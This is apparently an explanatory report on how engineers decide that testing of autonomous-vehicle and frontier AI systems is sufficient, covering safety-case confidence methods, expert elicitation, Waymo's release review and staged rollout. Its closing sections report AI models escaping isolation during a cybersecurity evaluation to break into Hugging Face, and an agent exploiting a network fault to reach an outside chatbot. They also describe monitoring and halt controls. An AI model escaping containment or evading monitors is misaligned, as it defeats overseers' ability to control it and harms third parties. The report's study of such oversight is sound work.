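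*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to carry such opinions from the evidence up to the top claim. A team could then stop gathering evidence once belief is high enough and uncertainty low enough. If the case falls short, the team needs more evidence when uncertainty is high, and needs to improve the detector when disbelief is high.

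### Implausible results

A method for quantifying confidence in a safety case may give sensible answers in its inventors' examples but fail elsewhere. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; shorter version published in 2017). They made small changes to the inventors' examples and checked whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results, and the other three had no worked example suitable for the test.

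One method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which, like subjective logic, distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards.

| Version of the case | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for every hazard | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Same as above, but with 19 other hazards described as one | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

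The method accepts the second version, although the evidence strongly suggests that one hazard is not under control. It rejects the third, which describes the same system with the same evidence. A company could therefore pass by splitting its well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

In one method based on belief networks, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on confidence that its list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%. Another method scores a list of hazards by asking, among other things, whether someone independent checked it and whether there are records of the staff's competence. A list could earn the top score even if those records showed that both the engineer who wrote it and the one who checked it were incompetent.

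Few of the methods had been tested on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale, and the method's results typically differed from theirs by about one point. The students' own ratings varied by nearly as much when they repeated the task. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did.

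Graydon and Holloway also found that few of the methods came with a clear rule for using the result. If a calculation gives 80% confidence, a reviewer needs to know whether that is too little, barely enough or plenty. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to release a critical system without much stronger evidence that the methods work.

Practitioners seem to share this caution. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 of them about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Only one spoke favourably of quantitative methods, having found that experts could give useful probabilities for a belief network.

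### Assurance 2.0 and the reply

Bloomfield and Rushby think the criticism is largely right about the methods it covers but does not apply to their own. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the main test of a safety case is whether belief in it is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. The test does not require certainty.

Reviewers first check that each claim follows logically from those below it, then search for defeaters. They must resolve each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. Small doubts can add up, so reviewers also limit how many they accept. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a software analysis tool might be acceptable but 100 would not. Reviewers calculate probabilities only after these checks, mainly to find weak points and compare arguments.

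Reviewers also ask how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure, which comes from the same I. J. Good as the estimate of unseen scenario types, is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. One that misses just over one in 1,000 has a 5% chance, so a clean run is about 15 times as likely from the better detector. If the team had used the same encounters for training, both detectors might pass easily. The ratio would then be close to one, and a clean run would give almost no evidence of which detector the team had.

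In response to the 21-hazard example, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that reviewers would reject the case before calculating anything, because one of its claims is plainly unsupported. For the incomplete list of hazards, their method gives far more sensible results by multiplying confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when confidence in the list is 0.1%.

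Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on splitting hazards is weaker. Averaging two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence gives 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the plain average to 91%. They call the example contrived and expect confidence in each smaller claim to be lower. Their method already allows a better answer, which is to weight each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the ten subclaims share the original one's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

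Even then, the average is suitable only for some claims. If half of all encounters happen at night, the average is a reasonable estimate of confidence that the car will handle the next one. But if the top claim is that the car controls two hazards, and confidence that it controls one of them is 50%, confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 50%.

The reply also makes much of the decision depend on the stages before the calculation, when reviewers have to recognise unsupported claims. An unsupported claim with 50% or 80% confidence is harder to spot than one with 0.1%. Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments showing, for example, that different assessors reach similar results, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples instead. Bloomfield and Rushby do not treat the final number as a verdict. In a presentation on the approach, NCC Group (2024) describes the outcome as a report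 in which evaluators state whether they judge the system adequately safe or unsafe.

The stopping rule is that a team can stop gathering evidence when no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision. In the pedestrian fragment, the team must run more tests because the absence of children from the test could change the decision, whereas a spelling mistake in the test log could not. The rule is a good way to choose the next test, but it is hard to satisfy for a learned component because one photograph of an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian might reveal a serious weakness.

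### Adding data quality to the calculation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) calculate how several known weaknesses in the evidence affect one failure probability, instead of assigning confidence to every claim. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* uses the example of a network that looks for stop signs on German roads. The network may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning, and the statistics must show this at 99.99% confidence. In a perfect test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149.

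The test is not perfect, because the car may leave Germany or meet a new design of sign. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails outside its operating domain. A monitor that catches some of the misses offsets part of this. Leaving out label errors for now, the probability of an unannounced miss is at most

t(1 − o − m) + o(1 − g)

where t is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, o is the probability of being outside the operating domain, m is the share of misses that the monitor catches, and g is the share of out-of-domain cases that the car recognises. The table shows how the permitted value of t changes as each factor enters the calculation, and what happens if 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

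| Factors included | Permitted miss rate with perfect labels | With 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Car is outside its domain 0.05% of the time | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS detects most trips outside Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Wrong labels matter because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one hides a real miss. With testing only, the network is then allowed fewer than 64 missed signs instead of 149. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, no test result would be good enough, however many images the team used, so the team would have to check its labels before paying for more images.

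The last two figures in the right-hand column may be too high. They are based on the assumption that the monitor catches hidden misses as often as visible ones, but the team can measure the monitor only on misses that the labels reveal. *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster by the same group (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues), gives a stricter formula with no credit for catching hidden misses. It would reduce the 0.15% in the last row to about 0.11%.

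The monitor is also harder to assess when the network is good, because there are fewer misses to test it on. The 30% is a cautious lower limit from a test in which the monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses. If it had caught the same share of only 100 misses, the lower limit would be about 25%, so the team might have to collect difficult images specifically to test the monitor.

This approach has the clearest stopping rule of those in this section. The team stops when the upper limit on the measured miss rate falls below the permitted rate. Kläs and colleagues pair this rule with a separate argument that the team has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, so meeting the target does not excuse the team from making easy improvements.

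The calculation can still be wrong if its inputs are, and some of them depend partly on judgement. The 0.05% figure for driving outside the domain draws on fleet data and on how often road signs changed in the past, but Kläs and colleagues say that such a figure usually needs expert estimates as well. They want these estimates to be pessimistic enough to meet the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, an expert could be too optimistic in at most one estimate in 10,000, and nobody has made enough estimates to show that they meet this standard.

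## Expert judgement and the decision to release

People supply some of the numbers in a safety case, such as how often a car will leave its operating domain. They also make less visible choices that can decide whether a component passes.

Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and it completes 4,000 test encounters. In one of them it finds the pedestrian but draws the box too small. A test that allows no misses needs about 3,000 encounters, and a test that allows one needs about 4,700. The detector therefore passes only if the engineers don't count the small box as a miss. They should decide before the test whether such a box counts.

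People also choose the acceptance criterion, the prior confidence θ and how rare a situation must be before the scenario catalogue may omit it. More test data will not settle these choices, but a company can ask several people, record their reasons and check how often such people have been right.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group estimate without a meeting. A coordinator sends each expert the same questions and collects the answers anonymously. The coordinator then sends back a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half, and asks anyone far from the median to explain why. The experts read the explanations and answer again. The rounds end when the answers stop changing much.

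Suppose five experts estimate how many of 1,000 pedestrians a detector will miss in heavy rain, and answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40. The fifth explains that water on the lens blocked an earlier camera's view. If the others had not known this, they should raise their estimates. But the fifth expert may lower their estimate to 6 to be closer to the group, and the panel would then look more certain after losing its most useful information.

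Anonymity in the Delphi method makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, list dominating personalities and group bias among the risks of putting all the experts in one room. However, the method does not check whether any of the experts are good at estimating, so a panel can agree on a wrong answer.

### Cooke's method

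Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s that gives more weight to experts who have been shown to be accurate. An analyst writes the questions that matter for the decision, then adds about ten seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For a pedestrian detector, a seed question might be how many dummies last year's version missed in 500 unpublished night-time runs.

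Each expert answers every question with three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance and a high value with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p<sub>i</sub> is the expected share for each band and s<sub>i</sub> is the share observed over N seed questions, the analyst calculates

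D = 2N × Σ s<sub>i</sub> ln(s<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two invented experts who answered ten seed questions.

| | Truth below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | D | Accuracy score |
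|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert B was far too confident, since B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values but contained only four. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by making every range very wide. Each expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score. Even if B scored twice as high as A for narrowness, A would get more than 99% of the weight. The usual version of the method also ignores any expert whose accuracy score is below a cut-off.

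The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. A common mistake is to average only the low and high values of their ranges. If two equally weighted experts give ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, this produces a narrow range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes.

### How accurate experts are

Most experts are inaccurate when they state how uncertain they are, for example by being overconfident. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 530 experts in 49 studies, who answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

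Some experts were consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much the experts would differ by chance alone. By chance, the real panel's average accuracy would have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that across 33 of these studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

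Cooke and colleagues tested the weights by setting them using 80% of the seed questions and scoring the panels on the rest. Weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The weighted panels were slightly less accurate (an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54), but their ranges were much narrower.

The way a panel's answers are combined also affects its single best estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without weights. Across all the studies, averaging the medians produced errors about 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's method.

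Cooke co-wrote both of these evaluations of his own method, and some specialists reject the method. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do well for a single best estimate, and recommend performance weights mainly for measuring uncertainty.

The method is also particularly difficult to apply to a learned component. Seed questions should resemble the real ones, but nobody has known answers about failures that happen once in a billion hours. Hanea and Nane warn that experts asked about very small percentages often give 0% as their low value, which implies a 5% chance that the rate is zero or less. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. An engineer who is good at predicting how often each of two sensors fails may therefore be a poor judge of how often they fail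 together.

There is very little evidence about how well people judge whole safety arguments. The experiment with 31 master's students, described in the previous section, measured how consistent their ratings were but could not measure accuracy, because no correct rating existed to compare them with.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that it reviews its cars' readiness before any safety-relevant software update, move to a new area or change of vehicle. Nine of its employees describe the review, which uses twelve criteria, in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

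| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible each attack is, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and injuries in conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
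| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often and how long cars stop improperly, get stranded or drive too slowly |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear |
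| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can identify new dangers and trigger action, including suspending the service |

Some of these criteria are measurements, while others depend on whether staff completed a process properly. The predicted crash rate combines real crashes with simulations of what would have happened in near misses. The review of vulnerable road users is a qualitative judgement, although it draws on measured results from the other criteria.

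The owner of each method recommends a target and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. Waymo (2020) described the board as executives from its safety, engineering and product teams. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower one after a disappointing result.

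Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues think it is not yet possible to combine every kind of risk into one number, so the committee and the board weigh the results as a whole. No criterion formally outranks another, and one poor result rarely means the risk is unreasonable, but single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted others already under way.

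The board can also approve a release with conditions. Suppose a new version is predicted to crash less often but to get stranded more often near fast roads. The board could allow it on city streets only, limit its mileage or introduce it in one city first.

This flexibility conflicts with the view that a car must pass every safety requirement separately. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman argues that the public would reject such cars, and that a good result on one measure should never make up for an unacceptable result on another. Koopman and Widen also argue for requiring several criteria at once.

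Waymo's criteria cover several of Koopman's concerns, including traffic rules and vulnerable road users. Waymo and Koopman disagree mainly about what should happen when a release misses one target. Koopman also objects to the attentive-driver model used in collision avoidance testing, because it covers only how a driver responds once a conflict is visible and leaves out earlier precautions, such as slowing down near a chaotic crowd.

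### Approval by the developer

Favarò and colleagues do not give the targets or state how confident the board must be that a release meets them. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use and later on minimum benchmarks. They cite other Waymo papers for details of how the company sets some targets. An outsider can see that the process covers the right subjects, but not whether a particular release passed comfortably, passed narrowly or missed a target that the board decided to overlook.

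The people who decide to release a learned component work for the company that profits from the release. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) tells regulators to ask whether a service's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) similarly points out that Waymo's published crash data is reported by the company itself.

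Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, acknowledge the concern that the writers of a safety case may include only favourable evidence. To address this, Waymo's safety case is written by a team separate from the people who developed and ran the methods, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, has also audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff, according to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025). The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures, but Waymo does not say in the quoted statement that the auditors judged whether the targets were strict enough.

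Waymo could also publish how accurately its staff have predicted crash rates. They make these predictions before each release, and the company later compares them with the actual rates on the road. The predictions would make nearly ideal seed questions for Cooke's method, because they come from the right field and the answers are known within weeks. Favarò and colleagues describe the comparison but give no figures for past releases.

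### When another month of testing is worth it

Further testing delays any benefit from a good product. Decision theorists weigh this delay against the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to be because of a test. A company should stop testing when the next test is unlikely to improve the decision enough to justify the delay and expense.

Suppose a new version of a braking system would be used for ten months before being replaced. Compared with the old version, a good one would save two lives a month and a bad one would cause three more deaths a month. The company is 90% sure that the new version is good. Releasing it now would save an expected 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 lives. The table compares this with testing first, assuming that the tests never reject a good version.

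| Plan | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release now | 15.0 |
| One-month test that catches every bad version | 16.2 |
| One-month test that catches 80% of bad versions | 15.7 |
| One-month test that catches half of bad versions | 14.9 |
| Two-month test that catches every bad version | 14.4 |

It is worth delaying release by a month to run the test that catches 80% of bad versions, but only once. If the version passes, the probability that it is bad falls from 10% to about 2%. Releasing it then would save an expected 17.0 lives over the remaining nine months, compared with 15.5 if release waited another month for the same test.

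A test has no value if the company would make the same decision whatever the result. In this example, release is the better choice if the probability of a bad version is below 40%, so a test that could only raise that probability from 10% to 30% would not be worth running.

The answer also depends on how much harm a bad version could do. If it would cause ten deaths a month instead of three, releasing now would save an expected eight lives, and even the two-month test would be well worth the wait. An assessor who cannot say how harmful a bad version might be has the same problem here as with the worst-case priors in conservative Bayesian inference.

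The calculation gives the same weight to a death the system causes as to one it fails to prevent, and many people would reject that weighting. A company may also weigh the decision differently from the public, because it loses revenue during a delay, while other road users bear much of the risk of an early release.

### RAND's case for releasing early

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from RAND, is the best-known study of the harm caused by waiting. It compares selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions examined, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

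RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | Before going on sale |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
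| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release does better partly because cars take decades to replace, so a 20-year delay in sales postpones most of the benefit. The cars also improve faster once many are on the road, because developers learn from the extra miles.

These results depend on the user's inputs, which Kalra and Groves (2017) list in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. They include how quickly people adopt automated vehicles, how safe the vehicles are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how much more people travel. The model calculates the deaths that follow from these assumptions but does not predict whether the assumptions will come true.

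The most important assumption is the link between sales and learning. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves argue that early and late release would lead to similar numbers of deaths only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record makes such improvement look more plausible, because the company reports a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers after covering only about a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. But its cars operate only in selected areas, so this does not show that a car for sale to anyone could have improved as quickly.

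A second problem is that nobody could confirm that a car was 10% safer before releasing it. By the formula in RAND's earlier study of test driving, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Releasing such cars would therefore mean trusting the developer's estimate, and a car that seemed 10% safer might really be 10% more dangerous. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra acknowledging that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate the required level of safety. The article also notes that the model leaves out the possibility of terrorists hacking the cars.

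Public reaction could also reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash might halt the whole industry. Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work.

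Totals can also hide who is harmed. In another of Koopman's examples, driverless cars are perfectly safe for their passengers but triple the number of pedestrians killed, from 7,522 a year to about 22,600. Total road deaths would still fall by almost half. Koopman nevertheless agrees with part of RAND's argument: a car that is no worse than human drivers and meets every other safety requirement should not have to be perfect before it is released.

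### Staged release

A company can avoid choosing between a full release and more testing by releasing the product to a few users first. In the braking example, suppose the company installs the new version in a tenth of its cars for a month, with monitoring that would catch 80% of bad versions. This plan saves an expected 15.8 lives, slightly more than an equally effective test without a release, because some drivers benefit during the trial. It also provides evidence from real traffic. But a bad version would harm people during the trial, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

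Waymo has long expanded in stages. It starts with people driving the cars in a new area, then lets the software drive with a trained operator on board, and removes the operator only after a separate review. In early 2020, its Arizona service provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10% had no operator. For each new release, the Safety Board now approves a fleet rollout schedule, a maximum mileage and each city's share of those miles.

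Staged release works only if monitoring can detect a problem before many people are hurt. The table shows how this might work for a robotaxi fleet that normally has 0.29 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles, as in Waymo's data. The hypothetical bad release has 1.61 per million miles, the human benchmark rate. The company withdraws a release if it reaches the number of airbag crashes given in the table within the trial mileage.

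| Trial mileage | Airbag crashes that trigger withdrawal | Chance of catching the bad release | Chance of withdrawing a normal one | Expected serious-injury crashes if the bad release completes the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 48% | 3% | 0.2 |
| 3 million | 3 | 86% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 5 million | 4 | 96% | 6% | 1.1 |

The last column uses the human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A longer trial detects more bad releases but puts more people at risk. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, a tenth of it would take about two months to cover 3 million miles. None of these trials would reveal a moderate increase in deaths, because deaths are far too rare.

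Like any stopping rule, the limit on harm has to be set before the trial. If staff may leave out crashes that another driver caused, the rule needs to define those crashes in advance, and the normal rate needs to exclude them too.

Somebody must be able and willing to withdraw the release quickly. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can suspend all or part of the service. A manufacturer that has sold its cars may have to persuade thousands of owners to install an update or visit a garage. The person with the authority to withdraw the release should not depend on the launch going well, because pressure to continue will be greatest when the early results are ambiguous.

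## How frontier AI developers decide that testing is sufficient

A robotaxi company can try new software in one city first, because it decides where its cars drive. The developer of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability, has much less control over how the model is used. Users may ask for a poem, a tax return or a computer virus, and they can connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, but a frontier model has no fixed operating domain to define that context.

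The claims are also harder to test than a detector's miss rate. Developers mainly need to show that the model will not seriously help someone plan a biological attack or a cyberattack (misuse), and that it will not take harmful actions that nobody intended (misalignment). Neither claim has an obvious unit, such as a mile or an encounter, for calculating a failure rate.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why established safety cases fit these models badly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas aircraft engineers write the specification first. There is often no agreed right answer to score the model against, so developers argue that it is no worse than an existing system, which may never have been certified either. When a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may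 also change the model after approval, which raises the same problem as retraining, except that the company may not know about the change.

### Numbers that start a review and words that end it

Developers set out their release rules in frontier safety frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one in its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it.

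OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, though what counts as "many" and "well-protected" is a matter of judgement.

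The numbers in the frameworks mostly determine when a developer must run a new assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements in techniques for using it had accumulated. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Both companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI has also defined how large a disaster must be to count as a systemic risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

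| Decision | Source of the rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| When to assess models again | Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better techniques |
| When to assess models again | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Which disasters count | OpenAI | More than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
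| Which capabilities need stronger safeguards | OpenAI | None, described in words |
| When the safeguards are good enough | OpenAI | None |

An acceptance criterion needs both a severity and a maximum frequency, as in aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths sets a severity but no maximum frequency, so nobody can calculate how much testing would be enough.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports the same gap across the industry. Its author searched developers' frameworks and related policy research and found that, with one exception, every number fixed in advance describes the capability that forces a developer to act, not the conditions that would allow work to continue. The exception was a five-level RAND scale for how well a company protects a model against theft. The usual requirement is that risk be "reduced to an acceptable level", with no definition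 of what level is acceptable. The author did the search with help from Anthropic's model Claude and could have missed something, but the published parts of OpenAI's rules fit this description.

The same essay describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for two thresholds, a higher one for resuming work than for stopping it. This would at least prevent a developer from stopping and restarting on the same evidence. Somebody would still have to define adequate safeguards for each capability.

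Developers have not kept to a fixed testing period. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) cites people involved who said that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found some concerning capabilities only after two months. By April 2025, staff and outside testers were getting "just days" for new models. Better tools may let testers work faster now, but a few days at the 2023 pace would have missed the GPT-4 capabilities that took two months to find.

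The developer's own executives sign off, as at Waymo. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Safety reviews before release

A release decision comes too late if a model can do damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that nobody was monitoring this model because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting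 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Threshold frameworks in general have this weakness, because the developer's estimate of a model's capability determines how closely anyone watches it. An estimate that is too low also removes the monitoring that might have corrected it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second warning that month. The company let some employees use a model trained for very long tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited use. The earlier evaluations had been a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing this model, and the small trial showed this before release.

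In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promises "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that the models behave as intended, but does not specify how much. It describes its monitoring more precisely. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

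*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

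OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model may enter the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The table follows the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Stage | Main protections | Evidence gathered before the stage begins |
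|---|---|---|
| Research in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out, which continue during the stage |
| Use by employees, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, including replays of past coding sessions |
| Public release | Alignment, filters, investigation of suspicious users | More safety tests and simulated attacks, alerts from employee use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

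OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, isolation no longer protects the company, so it has to rely more on evidence about the model's behaviour. Waymo made a similar change when it moved from cars with trained operators to empty cars. But a model that OpenAI's employees use can reach the company's source code and internal messages, so a failure could damage the systems it uses to build and monitor later models.

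According to the document, OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure excludes the time staff take to decide to give the order, which can be hours. On 20 September, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) exploited a faulty network setting during training to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

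OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This pause had a clearer criterion for ending than the August pause, because engineers could identify the fault, block the route at two independent layers and test the result. The company has no comparable check for "more evidence of alignment".

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long arguments about the risk from its Claude models, and outsiders review some of these arguments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By the August 2026 report, which covers the period to mid-July, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the earlier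 rating. Neither rating comes with a probability, so readers cannot tell how much the estimated risk has grown.

The August report is 186 pages long. According to the reader's guide *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, and only the misalignment argument has a formal structure.

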